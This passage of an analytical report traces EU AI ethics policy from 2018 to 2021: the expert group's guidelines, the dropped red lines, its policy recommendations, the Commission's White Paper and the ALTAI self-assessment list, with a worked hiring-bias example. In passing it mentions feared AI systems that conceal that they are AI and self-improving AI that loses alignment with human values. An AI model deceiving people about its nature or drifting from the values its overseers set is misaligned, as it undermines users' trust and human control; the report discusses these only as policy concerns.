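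| Privacy and data governance | Privacy, quality of data, access to data | Respect for privacy; data governance |
| Transparency | Traceability, explainability, communication | Transparency |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Avoiding unfair bias, accessibility, participation | Non-discrimination; design for all |
| Societal and environmental well-being | Sustainability, social impact, democracy | None |
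| Accountability | Auditing, reporting of harm, trade-offs, redress | Accountability |

The group made most of the changes by merging pairs of headings. Societal and environmental well-being is the exception, because none of the draft's ten headings corresponds to it. The draft covered its subjects mainly under the principle of beneficence, which included sustainable development, collective well-being and the protection of democracy. The group removed that principle but kept much of its content as a requirement.

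The table also helps to date the list of seven headings that lawmakers later used in Recital 27 of the AI Act. The list did not exist in December 2018, and the group settled on it within the following three months, so neither the panel on ethics nor AI4People can be its source.

The group handed over the guidelines in March 2019 and published them on 8 April. On the same day the Commission issued a communication, a formal policy statement, supporting the seven requirements and encouraging organisations to apply them. Smuha points out that few expert reports are followed by a communication, because every Commission department has to agree to it. She thinks agreement came quickly partly because the group's members had already argued through many of the differences the departments would have raised. The communication is the first firm evidence that official policy cited the group's work, and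 it came two years before the Commission proposed the AI Act.

### Red lines

The group had also considered naming AI applications that nobody in Europe should develop or use. It gave the task of drafting these red lines to Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz, and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the online retailer Zalando. According to Klöver and Fanta, the two held several workshops. Their list included research on autonomous weapons, the scoring of citizens as practised in China, automatic identification of people by facial recognition, and AI systems that conceal that they are AI.

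The December draft includes all four subjects, but as "critical concerns" on which the group had not agreed. *The Rules Governing AI Are Being Shaped by Tech Firms* (2021), a repost of a 2019 WIRED piece, also traces the change to that draft. The red lines were therefore gone before the public could comment on them.

What the group asked for changed along with the label. In the draft's section on critical concerns, the group warned about large-scale scoring by public authorities and asked for transparency and, ideally, an opt-out where scoring takes place in a limited area of life. On facial recognition, it wrote that developers should assume people have not consented to being identified unless the law or the protection of core values clearly justifies it. The group was firmest on weapons, where it backed the European Parliament's call for a legally binding position. The draft's chapter on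 rights still contained one absolute statement: "Citizens should never be subject to systematic scoring by government."

Metzinger blames industry for the removal. He told EUobserver that Ala-Pietilä, a former Nokia executive, instructed him to remove every reference to "non-negotiable" uses, and that industry representatives had threatened to leave if the word stayed. Pachl told Klöver and Fanta that Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, the head of DIGITALEUROPE, had worked to remove the term "red lines". Bonefeld-Dahl declined to comment to them. In DIGITALEUROPE's *AI Ethics guidelines* (2019), her statement on the day of publication, she praised the group's diversity and argued for testing the guidelines in practice to avoid "unforeseen consequences of policy making", but did not mention red lines.

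Two members from different organisations gave compatible accounts. But both were on the losing side, and their accounts do not show how many members opposed the red lines or whether all the opponents were from industry. Gry Hasselbalch, a member from the Danish organisation DataEthics.eu, confirms that the group discussed red lines from the start. In *A human centric approach to AI*, however, she calls the public picture of industry against civil society very simplistic, since each side had competing interests of its own. Bergmann's role supports her view, as he worked for a company and helped write the list.

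Smuha responds to complaints about industry's power by arguing that the group worked by consensus, so no set of members could impose its views on the others. She adds that every member could have written a dissenting opinion and none did. Her argument is stronger for what went into the text than for what was left out. Under a consensus rule, a determined minority can block a clause by threatening to leave, as Metzinger describes. A vote would not have helped Metzinger much, because if 26 of the 52 members were from industry and voted together, the other 26 could not have formed a majority.

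According to EUobserver, Google's representative, Jacob Uszkoreit, suggested copying part of the company's AI principles into the guidelines, and the other members refused.

Metzinger slightly overstated the case when he told Klöver and Fanta that the final document contained no non-negotiable principles. In the new section on trade-offs, the group wrote that some fundamental rights, such as human dignity, are absolute and cannot be balanced against other aims. It also wrote that developers who can find no ethically acceptable trade-off should not go ahead with the system in that form. But the group left developers to decide when this applies, and it named no use that always fails the test. Lawmakers later named such uses when they banned practices such as social scoring in the AI Act.

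### Long-term risks

Metzinger also lost an argument over the risks of much more advanced AI, in which his main opponents were other academics. The December draft has a short section on "potential longer-term concerns", with three examples. The first is artificial consciousness, which the group thought could create a great deal of suffering in machines. The second is artificial moral agents, systems that make and act on their own moral judgments, which might make it harder to hold humans responsible. The third is general AI that repeatedly improves itself and might lose its alignment with human values, even if its designers had carefully built those values in.

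The draft acknowledged that these scenarios were speculative and perhaps very unlikely. The argument for including them was that the damage could be so great that it made sense to put some resources into reducing the uncertainty. Critics argued that such systems were not a realistic prospect and did not belong in the document. The draft also stated that all AI was still domain-specific, which was reasonable in 2018, before general-purpose models became common.

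The group said in the draft that it had not agreed on this section and asked the public for views. The comments were as divided as the members. Klöver and Fanta report that Dignum and Floridi threatened to withdraw if the concerns stayed in. According to Smuha, the group argued about the subject until the last hour of its last meeting before adopting the guidelines, in March 2019. The mathematician Olle Häggström worked with Metzinger on replacement text late in the process, but he reports in *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2019) that none of it reached the final version.

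Only a footnote remained, according to which some members regard such systems as possible long-term risks while "many others consider this unrealistic". Smuha writes that members widely agreed that assessing long-term risks was important, but disagreed about whether these scenarios counted. She again says that the division often did not follow members' backgrounds. The reported threats to leave fit this, because they came from company representatives in the dispute over red lines and from two academics in this one.

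### "Ethics washing"

Metzinger published his objections in the German newspaper Der Tagesspiegel when the guidelines appeared. He called the guidelines a compromise "of which I am not proud", but also the best in the world on the subject. According to Häggström's quotations from the article, he thought their basis in European fundamental rights was excellent and the choice of principles at least acceptable. But he thought the group had destroyed the guidelines' substance on long-term risks, concrete applications and case studies.

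His main charge was "ethics washing", by which he meant that companies organise and encourage ethical debate to buy time, so that governments delay or abandon binding rules. He also accused politicians of using ethics as a substitute for regulation. In excerpts in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*, he described the guidelines' central idea as a way of developing future markets, with ethics as decoration for an investment strategy.

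As part of its investment strategy, the Commission planned to put €1.5 billion into AI research and innovation between 2018 and 2020, 70% more than before, according to a survey of EU policy by Stix (2021). Stix also found that the emphasis on ethical AI could distinguish Europe from the United States and China. In its draft guidelines, the expert group presented ethics as a source of user trust, wider adoption and "responsible competitiveness". The group therefore expected ethics to help business, though a company can profit from ethical rules and still follow them.

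Klöver and Fanta give more specific evidence for the claim about delay, reporting that the group suspended its discussion of legislation in November 2018. The pause benefited DIGITALEUROPE, which saw little need for stricter laws, but Klöver and Fanta attribute it to the group's fear that the guidelines would not be ready in time. The group still published its policy recommendations on 26 June 2019, about a month later than the draft had promised.

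Smuha replied to the broader charge with four points. First, critics of the guidelines' non-binding status were blaming the wrong body, because the Commission had asked for non-binding guidelines and expert groups cannot make law. Second, many EU laws already applied to AI, and the Commission was reviewing several of them. Third, nobody had declared a moratorium on new rules. Fourth, the same group had since recommended that the Commission consider binding requirements for AI with a significant effect on people's lives.

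Her last point is the strongest, because a group that existed to prevent regulation would have been unlikely to recommend it. Her first point only moves the complaint from the group to the Commission, which Metzinger had also criticised. Neither side could settle the matter in 2019 because it depended on what the Commission did next. The Commission proposed the AI Act two years later, so the guidelines did not prevent binding law, but it is harder to know whether they delayed it.

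Other members took positions in between. Hasselbalch accepted that people could misuse honest work on ethics, and called for an end to secrecy about how institutions choose members of such groups. She argued that ethics can prompt laws but does not replace them, and that subjects such as citizen scoring and autonomous weapons needed regulation. She still considered the negotiation a success. Access Now feared that too much attention to ethics would distract from enforceable rights, but thought the guidelines should be easier to turn into law because they were based on the EU Charter.

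Metzinger also objected to the term "trustworthy AI", which he called "conceptual nonsense". He argued that only people can be trustworthy or untrustworthy, and that a dishonest company or government with reliable AI will be more effective at behaving badly.

Commenters on the draft had made a similar point about machines, and the group had already answered it in the final text by adding a paragraph. This explained that trustworthiness applies to the whole system in its context, including the people and organisations that develop, deploy and use it. The addition largely concedes Metzinger's point about the word. In theory it also deals with the dishonest company he described, because an AI with an untrustworthy owner would not count as trustworthy, however well it works. In practice, the guidelines are voluntary, so the company itself decides whether it meets the definition.

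## The policy recommendations and the White Paper, 2019–2020

On 26 June 2019, less than three months after the ethics guidelines, the expert group published its advice on law in a second report, *Policy and investment recommendations for trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*. The report makes 33 non-binding recommendations to the EU institutions and national governments. Most concern the spread of AI through the economy and money for research, skills and infrastructure. *The Work of the European Commission HLEG-AI*, by the group's vice-chair, Barry O'Sullivan, lists all of them by number. Only five, numbers 26 to 30, come under governance and regulation.

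### Recommendations on law

Recommendation 26 was to base AI policy on risk, with stricter rules where the possible harm is greater. The group also wanted a precautionary approach to especially risky AI, according to *Policy and Investment Recommendations for Trustworthy AI*, a summary by ALLAI, which members of the group founded. Under the precautionary principle, authorities may act against a serious possible harm before they have proof of it.

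In Recommendation 27, the group asked policymakers to map and evaluate all existing EU laws particularly relevant to AI, according to *Two new developments from the EU High-Level Working Group on AI* (2019), a post on the law firm blog Inside Privacy. The group suspected that data protection rules might be too rigid about researchers' access to public data, and too weak because their duties on transparency and explanation do not cover non-personal data.

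In recommendation 28 the group asked policymakers to consider new regulation. One option was to require a trustworthy AI assessment of any system that could significantly affect people's lives. This would have made something like the guidelines' voluntary questions compulsory. In recommendations 29 and 30 the group asked whether existing bodies had the right powers and enough capacity, and called for governance mechanisms for a single European market in trustworthy AI. Neither heading includes a call for a new EU agency, which SHERPA later proposed.

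Elsewhere in the report, the group recommended a ban on mass-scale scoring of individuals, a firmer position than in its December 2018 draft. It urged governments to refrain from disproportionate mass surveillance and unjustified biometric tracking. It warned that governments might be tempted to build a pervasive surveillance system for security, but that this would be "extremely dangerous if pushed to extreme levels", as quoted in VentureBeat's *EU AI experts urge nations to avoid mass surveillance* (2019). It also proposed "mandatory self-identification", under which anyone who deploys an AI system must disclose that it is not human, according to JURIST's *EU policy experts recommending limiting AI surveillance* (2019).

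The term "red lines" also came back. Hasselbalch (2019), in *EU High Level Expert Group on AI launches policy recommendations*, reports raising all the old "critical concerns" again while the group was writing its recommendations. Recommendation 29.3 called for a dialogue with affected people to define red lines and mentioned possible prohibition. Apart from scoring, the group mostly left others to decide what to forbid.

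In recommendation 4.1, the group proposed that children have an unmonitored space in which to grow up, and a "clean slate" for data stored about them when they reach adulthood. It also proposed 720 professorial chairs in AI ethics, one for every major European university.

The chairs resemble a proposal Metzinger (2019) made at a European Parliament seminar in March. To train a new generation of experts in applied AI ethics, he asked for 12.5% of the investment to go to a European ethics hub and a teaching network across all universities. He also represented the European University Association in the group, so the universities he spoke for stood to gain. Hasselbalch supported a research network on trustworthy AI that would include lawyers, engineers and social scientists as well as philosophers, and the group recommended such a network. She worried that if the money went to a single centre,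 influence would be concentrated there too.

Besides advising lawmakers, the group recommended that AI projects funded under Horizon Europe meet conditions based on its ethics guidelines (Science|Business, *Commission-appointed panel publishes recommendations for artificial intelligence research*, 2019). SHERPA later made a similar recommendation, so the idea did not start with the funded projects.

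Access Now, in *European Union more big words on AI but where are the actions*, complained that the overriding aim was to get as much AI into use as soon as possible, though it welcomed the proposed ban on scoring. Veale (2020), in *A Critical Take on the Policy Recommendations*, criticised the group's range of expertise and its neglect of power and infrastructure in the digital economy. The group had, however, suggested that competition authorities consider data advantages when assessing market power.

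### The White Paper

Ursula von der Leyen, who became European Commission president in December 2019, had promised legislation on the "human and ethical implications" of AI within her first 100 days. Within that time, on 19 February 2020, the Commission instead published its *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence*, a set of options. Its first half covers investment and skills, and its second half covers regulation. The Commission excluded military uses from the start.

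The Commission listed all seven requirements and reported on the trial of the guidelines' assessment list, which more than 350 organisations had tested in the second half of 2019. It said a key result was that existing rules already reflected a number of the requirements, but that in many sectors no law specifically covered transparency, traceability or human oversight. A questionnaire trial is an unusual source for a finding about EU law, and the Commission did not include a sector-by-sector comparison to support it.

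The Commission wanted binding requirements only for high-risk uses, which it proposed to identify by two conditions. The system had to be in a sector where significant risks are likely, such as health care, transport, energy or parts of the public sector. The law would list all of these sectors. The system also had to be used in a way that made significant risks likely. A system that diagnoses hospital patients could meet both conditions, while software that schedules their appointments would normally meet only the first.

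As an exception, recruitment and other uses that affect workers' rights would count as high-risk in every sector. So would remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition in public places, and other intrusive surveillance.

High-risk systems would have to meet requirements under six headings, which the Commission said it had drawn up "taking into account" the group's guidelines. The table matches these headings by subject with the group's seven requirements.

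| Requirement in the ethics guidelines | What the Commission considered for high-risk uses |
|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | Human review before or after a decision takes effect, live monitoring with a way to stop the system, or limits built into the design |
| Technical robustness and safety | Accuracy, reproducible results, handling of errors, resistance to attack |
| Privacy and data governance | Rules on training data and records of it; privacy mostly left to existing data protection law |
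| Transparency | Documentation, information on a system's abilities and limits, telling people that they are dealing with AI |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Training data representative enough to avoid unlawful discrimination |
| Societal and environmental well-being | None |
| Accountability | No separate heading, but record-keeping, checks before sale and access to the courts |

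The sixth heading, on remote biometric identification, has no single counterpart in the guidelines. The Commission narrowed fairness by tying it to discrimination that the law already forbids. It moved societal and environmental well-being out of the regulatory half. It suggested this instead as a principle for its investment plan with national governments, and said it would consider ways to encourage AI that saves energy.

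Providers would have to pass a conformity assessment before selling a high-risk system. The assessment could include testing, inspection and checks of the algorithms and training data. Providers of other systems could choose to use a quality label, and its requirements would then be binding. The Commission preferred supervision by a network of national authorities, possibly with a committee of experts.

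The Commission proposed no new ban on any use of AI and did not mention mass scoring. A draft leaked in January had suggested a five-year moratorium on facial recognition in public spaces, according to MIT Technology Review, but in the final version the Commission promised only a "broad European debate" on the subject. Veale told the magazine that early Commission drafts are often bolder than the final text for tactical reasons, so the moratorium's removal is not good evidence of lobbying.

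The Commission invited comments until 19 May 2020, and funded projects were among those that replied.

### Two members' objections

Coeckelbergh and Metzinger, two of the group's philosophers, criticised the process in *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics*, published in Tagesspiegel Background in April 2020. They wrote that the Commission had produced the White Paper "without any direct input" from the expert group, without waiting for its final results and without sending members a copy, and that members had read about it in the press. They concluded that the few ethicists in the group had been "nothing but a fig leaf".

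As members, both could tell whether officials had consulted the group as a whole, but they could less easily tell whether the drafters had used its published work or talked to individual members.

Coeckelbergh and Metzinger also complained that the Commission had "purged" the document of any substantive ethical position and had left out both the 720 chairs and lethal autonomous weapons. The Commission did propose a network of leading universities and master's programmes, and suggested turning the ethics guidelines' assessment list into a curriculum for AI developers, but it offered nothing for training ethicists. On autonomous weapons, the European Parliament had voted by 566 to 47 in 2018 for talks on a binding international ban. Coeckelbergh and Metzinger suspected that the arms industry had intervened, but gave no evidence. The Commission had openly excluded all military uses, which explains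 the omission of these weapons but does not justify it.

The rest of the White Paper kept most of the seven requirements in some form and described the harms of AI largely as breaches of fundamental rights, which were also the basis of the group's ethics. "Purged" is therefore too strong a word for it. Metzinger had complained in 2019 that politicians used ethics as a substitute for regulation. Now the Commission was preparing regulation, and much of the ethical vocabulary had become legal.

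Coeckelbergh and Metzinger's objection to the risk test is better founded. They called the split between high and low risk too coarse, because applications move from one use to another, risk changes over time and ethical problems arise in every sector. Anything without a high-risk label could enter the market and do harm later or somewhere unexpected. Frederike Kaltheuner, a technology policy fellow at Mozilla, made a similar point to MIT Technology Review, saying that the rules would not cover advertising technology. The Commission's own exceptions support the critics, because it would not have needed to exempt recruitment and facial recognition from its list of sectors if it had trusted the list. The exceptions also weaken Coeckelbergh and Metzinger's further charge that the Commission was leaving the private sector alone, since private employers recruit too.

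The two philosophers were glad that the Commission had kept the idea of trustworthiness, although they had doubts about the word. They also welcomed its attention to "mental safety risks" and the link it made between AI and climate policy. As ethicists, they thought the conformity assessments were the strongest proposal, because checks before sale encourage developers to build ethics in from the beginning. They objected that only high-risk systems would have to pass them.

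### How much of the advice reached the White Paper

The European Commission gives a more favourable account on its web page about the group. It calls the group's work "central to the development of the Commission's approach" and lists the White Paper among the initiatives that used the recommendations as a resource. The Commission had set up the group and had reason to present it as useful, and it names no recommendation that its officials adopted. Both accounts could be true, because officials could have used the group's documents while ignoring its members.

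The documents suggest that the group's two reports had different levels of influence. The ethics guidelines reach the third level, resemblance. The Commission cited the guidelines and the group's definition of AI, and it used the guidelines' assessment list as evidence. Most of the requirements it proposed match the guidelines' headings.

The evidence that the June 2019 recommendations influenced the White Paper is much weaker. The Commission did not mention them in it, and where the two texts agree, there are other possible sources. On risk-based rules, the Commission cited Germany's Data Ethics Commission, which had called for five levels, from no regulation to a complete ban. It modelled the conformity assessments on those that EU law already required for many products. The duty to tell people that they are dealing with AI was already in the ethics guidelines, and the Commission noted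 that data protection law had similar rules. The ban on mass scoring, the clean slate for children and the 720 chairs were more distinctive ideas and would have been the best evidence of borrowing, but none of them is in the White Paper. The group's mandate is evidence of contact with the Commission, but the general resemblance between the texts could have come from elsewhere.

Neither report reaches the fourth level, at which the White Paper would have been different without it. Von der Leyen's promise and the Commission's fear that national rules would split the single market are enough to explain why it wanted to regulate. The best candidate for an effect at this level is the finding that existing law did not specifically cover transparency, traceability and human oversight. The Commission attributed this finding to the trial of the group's list and then proposed requirements on all three.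 But in the same paper it argued, without reference to the group, that opaque systems make existing laws hard to enforce. That argument alone could have led the Commission to require records and information, though it is less clear that it would have led the Commission to require human oversight.

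## The Assessment List for Trustworthy AI, 2019–2020

On 26 June 2019, the expert group began a public trial of a voluntary assessment list from the third chapter of the ethics guidelines. The same day, it suggested a compulsory assessment in its policy recommendations. The group published the revised list, the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI), on 17 July 2020.

The White Paper came out after the trial but before the final list was published. The officials who drafted it had the trial results to work from, so any effect of the final version on the law could only have come later.

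### The trial

The trial opened in Brussels at the first assembly of the European AI Alliance, a forum the Commission had set up for public discussion of AI policy. More than 300 organisations had already expressed interest, according to AIhub's *EU artificial intelligence ethics checklist ready for testing* (2019). A few days before the trial closed on 1 December, the law firm Reed Smith reported over 450 registrations in *Is your AI trustworthy?*. The Commission counted over 350 participants. If both figures count the same kind of participant, around a fifth of those who registered gave no feedback.

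In *Pilot the Assessment List of the Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, the European Commission calls the participants "stakeholders" and does not break them down by size, sector or country. They were volunteers, so organisations that already cared about AI ethics were probably over-represented. This makes their complaints stronger evidence of problems with the list, since less interested organisations would have had less patience with it.

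The group collected feedback through an online survey, which had separate questionnaires for technical and non-technical staff, according to DataEthics' *New Assessment List for Trustworthy AI*. Participants could also post comments and examples of good practice on the AI Alliance's website. The group held fifty in-depth interviews with organisations chosen from those that had asked to take part.

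In *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, the introduction to the web version, the expert group names four areas that needed work: feasibility, content, structure, and the relation to existing rules and best practices. The group shortened the list, removed overlapping questions, and cut adjectives that readers could interpret differently. It let users skip questions that their earlier answers had made irrelevant, and it separated legal obligations from recommendations, a distinction that had already caused trouble in the first draft of the guidelines.

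Some of the rewording made it harder for developers to answer yes. In the 2019 pilot version, the group asked whether developers had assessed and acknowledged the limitations of their datasets. In ALTAI, in 2020, it asked whether they had set up processes to test and monitor for bias throughout the system's life. A company that had only noted a shortage of women in its data could have answered yes to the first question but not to the second.

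The group also gave fundamental rights more prominence. The pilot version, which *Considerations in assessing trustworthy AI* reproduces in part, had a question under the human agency and oversight requirement about a fundamental rights impact assessment. In ALTAI, this assessment became a separate step for organisations to complete before starting on the seven requirements.

Catelijne Muller of ALLAI and Andrea Renda led the revision, and other members worked on particular requirements. Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl of DIGITALEUROPE and Fanny Hidvegi of Access Now revised the questions on privacy. Their organisations had taken very different views of regulation, but they probably had less to disagree about in a voluntary questionnaire than in the red lines.

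### The questions and the web tool

ALTAI is for organisations that develop, buy or use AI. They can leave out questions or add their own to suit their sector.

The rights assessment comes first. In *Fundamental Rights*, the expert group suggests four main questions. They cover whether a system could discriminate on grounds such as sex, ethnic origin, religion, disability or age, and how it affects children's rights, privacy and data protection, and the freedoms of expression and assembly. For most of these subjects, the group also asks about processes for finding and correcting harm. The group presents the questions as examples, and the EU Charter covers many other rights, including fair working conditions and an effective remedy in court.

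The main list has a section for each of the seven requirements. The examples in the table are paraphrases, several of them from the summary in Inside Global Tech's *EU High-Level Working Group Publishes Self Assessment for Trustworthy AI* (2020).

| Requirement | Subjects | Example of a question |
|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | Effects on people's choices, human oversight | Could users be unsure whether they are dealing with a human or an AI system? |
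| Technical robustness and safety | Attacks, safety, accuracy, reliability | Is there a procedure for results in which the system has low confidence? |
| Privacy and data governance | Data protection, people's rights over their data | Does the design allow people to withdraw their consent? |
| Transparency | Traceability, explanation, communication | Does the organisation explain the system's decisions to its users? |
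| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Unfair bias, accessibility, participation | Can people with disabilities use the interface? |
| Societal and environmental well-being | Environment, work and skills, democracy | Could the system cause workers to lose skills, and what has the organisation done about it? |
| Accountability | Auditing, risk management, redress | Can independent third parties audit the system? |

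ALTAI and the White Paper differ most on societal and environmental well-being, which the Commission had left out of its plans for regulation. The group included questions about energy use and carbon emissions, and about whether an employer had consulted workers and their trade unions before introducing the system.

Barry O'Sullivan, the group's vice-chair, and his University College Cork team at the Insight Centre for Data Analytics built a web version of the list, which the university makes available to users in any country. Science Foundation Ireland, the national research funder, funded the work, with a contribution from the EU's regional development fund. Publicly funded researchers therefore helped to produce the list's most practical form, but not through a Horizon 2020 ethics project.

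AI4Europe's *ALTAI Assessment Tool* describes the ALTAI website as a prototype. Users create an account to answer the questions and can edit their answers later. Some questions only collect a description of the system, while others affect the recommendations users receive at the end. Users also rate how well their organisation meets each requirement. The site turns these self-assessments into a chart, and nobody else checks the answers.

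The expert group's instructions, *How to complete ALTAI*, recommend a team that includes developers, data scientists, procurement officers, lawyers, managers and the staff who will work with the system. The suggested roles do not include the people the system makes decisions about, although some questions concern consulting them. The results are confidential to the user, and the group does not guarantee that a system with good results meets the seven requirements.

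### A hiring tool

Suppose a company uses AI to screen job applications from 1,000 men and 1,000 women, and the system shortlists 200 of the men and 120 of the women. The shortlisting rates are 20% and 12%, so the women's rate is 0.6 times the men's.

Researchers on AI fairness often compare such ratios with the "80% rule" from American employment practice. Under this rule, a ratio between 0.8 and 1.25 counts as fair, according to Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine. The company would have to shortlist at least 160 women to pass. ALTAI's questions on bias contain no such threshold, so the company has to decide for itself whether 0.6 is a problem.

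In the opening rights assessment, the group asks whether the system could discriminate on the basis of sex. With a ratio of 0.6, the answer is yes. The group then asks whether the company has processes to test for discrimination and correct it. The company can say yes if an analyst calculates the ratio every three months and a manager is responsible for acting on it. The group sets no deadline for closing the gap.

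**Does the company use a common definition of fairness, and did it consider others?** The system fails if fairness means equal shortlisting rates, but it can pass under another common definition, equal opportunity, which requires only that qualified men and qualified women have the same chance of being shortlisted. If 400 of the men and 240 of the women are qualified, and the system shortlists half of each qualified group and nobody else, it still shortlists 200 men and 120 women but meets the second definition.

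The company could therefore choose the definition under which its system passes. If it used its past hiring decisions to determine who was qualified, any bias in those decisions is now part of its fairness test. The group also asks whether the company consulted the affected communities about the definition and whether it has a way to measure fairness. These questions are good at exposing a convenient choice, but the company can answer no and still proceed.

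**What kind of human oversight does the system have?** The group distinguishes between a person who can intervene in every decision, a person who monitors the system as it runs, and a person who decides when and whether to use it. If recruiters read only the shortlisted applications, nobody looks at the 800 men and 880 women the system rejected. According to ALTAI's glossary, less human oversight calls for more testing and stricter governance, but the group lets the company decide how much testing and governance to add.

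An email address at the bottom of the rejection letter might be enough to answer yes to the question of whether people can report bias. But a rejected applicant knows only her own result, not the two shortlisting rates, so she has little reason to suspect a pattern and report it.

**Does the system have "redress by design"?** The group uses this term for arrangements, planned from the design stage, to detect and correct wrong decisions. The company could let applicants ask a recruiter to reconsider. If it finds it has no such arrangement, it alone decides whether to add one.

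If the company answers these questions honestly, it will know about the disparity and have a written record of who decided what, which could make the gap harder to ignore inside the company. But the company could also answer every question truthfully and continue to shortlist 12% of women. Laws against sex discrimination in employment would still apply, and the Commission stresses that neither the guidelines nor the list replaces existing legal duties.

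### Questions compared with tasks

In SHERPA and SIENNA's ethics by design, Dainow and Brey organise tasks by phase of development, so the company's team would examine its past hiring records before importing them. The expert group instead organised ALTAI by requirement. Many of ALTAI's questions begin with "Did you", which suits reviewing finished work better than planning.

ALTAI is more useful than Dainow and Brey's guidance to a company that bought its hiring tool from a supplier. The company did not help design the system and may never see the training data, but it can still examine its own oversight, complaints procedure and results. Dainow and Brey also wrote guidance for users, but their detailed development tasks are of little use to a buyer.

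Dainow and Brey named circumstances in which developers should stop, as the expert group did in its 2019 guidelines. In ALTAI, the group asks whether an organisation documents conflicts between requirements and explains its decisions about them.

PANELFIT, the third funded project, borrowed from the list and made it stricter. *Resolving biases*, part of its data protection guidelines, turns the expert group's questions about bias into statements that organisations can tick. The wording follows the pilot version, down to the phrase about assessing and acknowledging limitations, so the idea passed from the expert group to the funded project. *Resolving biases* adds that an organisation should retrain a biased system, and should not deploy it if the organisation cannot remove the unfair bias. Under that advice, the hiring company would have to fix its tool or give it up once it accepted that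 the disparity was unfair.

### ALTAI in use

*Exploring the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI* (Borg, Bronson and colleagues, 2021) is one of the most detailed accounts of applying ALTAI. It describes a trial on SMIRK, a prototype that brakes a car when it detects a pedestrian. SMIRK first uses radar to look for an imminent collision, then uses a neural network to decide whether a camera image shows a person.

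Two students drafted the answers, two researchers revised them with more attention to ethics, and four engineers from industry checked the result. Most questions applied, and those that didn't were mainly about systems that talk to people, such as whether users might become attached to them. Drivers interact with the whole car rather than its braking software, so some decisions about communication belonged to the carmaker. Borg and colleagues also concluded that a supplier of one component could not, on its own, answer the larger questions about society and the environment.

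The exercise led them to propose that the software report whether it was ready to act, perhaps through a dashboard light, so that drivers would not rely on SMIRK in conditions it cannot handle. The questions about detecting unwanted behaviour exposed a difficulty with learning from mistakes. Engineers can identify a missed pedestrian by comparing SMIRK's output with the driver's own braking, but they need the driver to tell them when SMIRK brakes for no reason, for example by pressing a feedback button.

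Borg and colleagues found the list unbalanced, with 21 main questions on technical robustness and safety and 11 on human agency and oversight. They suggested splitting the section on technical robustness and safety in two and adding references to existing safety and security standards, which car engineers already use. For the next revision, they recommended less repetition and separate versions for particular industries and for different stages of a system's life. The group had already cut repetition after the trial, but these users evidently still found too much. The request for versions by stage resembles the ethics by design approach that SIENNA was offering.

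This is good evidence that a team can use ALTAI during development and get practical ideas from it. It is weaker evidence about ordinary companies, because the supplier in the study was fictional, SMIRK was a research prototype, and some of the researchers were developing it themselves. They had no customer deadline and no sales to lose. They also did not measure whether the list made SMIRK safer.

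Later researchers mostly treat ALTAI as a starting point. *Bridging Ethical Principles and Algorithmic Methods* (2025) describes it as one of the earliest and most widely recognised frameworks for assessing trustworthy AI. According to *E-LENS* (2025), a paper on checking AI systems against ethical principles, ALTAI was a significant step, but it does not adapt its guidance to an organisation's experience with AI ethics and offers few recommendations that industry can act on.

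*TAI Scan Tool* (2025) presents a self-assessment tool that needs very little user input and relies on a language model with access to reference documents. Its bibliography includes ALTAI and several newer tools for checking compliance with the AI Act. The newer tools address whether a system is legal, a question the expert group deliberately left out.

Public bodies have also used the list as a reference. *AI Assessment Tool Checklist*, by the Dutch interior ministry (MinBZK), reviewed software for assessing AI. The software got full marks for letting users fill in questionnaires such as ALTAI, but none for technical tests, because it supported "only" discussion. ALTAI has the same limitation, since users can report that a test took place but cannot run one on the website.

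The number of organisations that have completed the list is much harder to establish. The Insight Centre's team could count accounts on its site, but anyone can also download the list and fill it in privately. Because the results are confidential, outsiders cannot compare scores or see what organisations changed afterwards.

### Voluntary self-assessment

Because the list is voluntary, a company can start using it immediately, without waiting for a regulator to classify its system. The list also covers subjects that lawmakers may not regulate, such as energy use or the loss of skills. The answers are confidential, so staff can admit to a problem without giving evidence to a competitor or a journalist.

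The discussion that an assessment list prompts may matter more than the answers. According to a summary by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, Madaio and colleagues suggest that prompting discussion may be the greatest benefit of a fairness checklist, and they wanted affected people and outside experts to take part as well as developers. In the hiring example, a recruiter might learn for the first time that nobody reads the rejected applications. Borg and colleagues' study supports this argument, since their ideas came from comparing the views of students, researchers and engineers.

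Expert advisers and officials also hoped that trustworthy AI would sell better. When the list came out, Margrethe Vestager, the Commission's executive vice-president, called it "a practical guide" for those who develop or use AI, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *The Commission welcomes final Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*. Sirpa Rautio, director of the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights, makes a similar case in the foreword to the agency's *Assessing high-risk AI* (2025), arguing that protecting rights supports the trust that innovation needs.

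A company gains little trust from an assessment that nobody else sees. Inside Global Tech noted that in 2020 companies had no certificate or other formal way to show that they had used ALTAI. The White Paper's voluntary quality label could have provided one. Without a label or a penalty, the list depends on organisations that want to do well, and their systems are likely to need it least.

Self-assessment also means that the people who built or bought a system judge it. They know it best, but they have reasons to see it favourably, and some may have deadlines to meet or bonuses that depend on its release. The hiring company's choice of definition shows how people can favour their own system without lying. An outside auditor could ask why the company chose equal opportunity and how it decided who was qualified.

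The discussion argument is strongest when problems are cheap to fix. A dashboard light costs little compared with the rest of a braking system. If closing the gap between men and women required replacing the hiring software, managers would have more reason to keep the software and discuss the problem at length.

ALTAI would have been hard to enforce as it stood, because many of its questions concern whether an organisation "considered" something or "put in place" a process. An inspector can check a test result or a log of decisions far more easily than whether a team considered the diversity of its data. To turn the list into law, the Commission would have had to specify what companies must do, what records they must keep and who may look at them.

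## What the projects told lawmakers and research officials, 2020–2021

While the expert group was finishing ALTAI, the Commission was collecting opinions on a future AI law. SIENNA and SHERPA both sent in theirs. Rodrigues and colleagues list seven consultations that SIENNA answered between May and November 2020. Four came from bodies outside the EU institutions: UNESCO, which is the UN's agency for education, science and culture, the UN children's fund UNICEF, the UN Committee on the Rights of the Child, and a French committee on digital ethics. The other three concerned EU legislation:

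- In May, SIENNA and SHERPA commented jointly on a draft report by the European Parliament's legal affairs committee, which was preparing a request for a law on AI ethics. Trilateral Research led the reply.
- In June, SIENNA answered the Commission's consultation on the White Paper. Its Polish partner, the Helsinki Foundation for Human Rights, led the reply.
- In September, SIENNA commented on the Commission's inception impact assessment, a short document in which officials outline the options for a law before they study them in detail. Trilateral led again.

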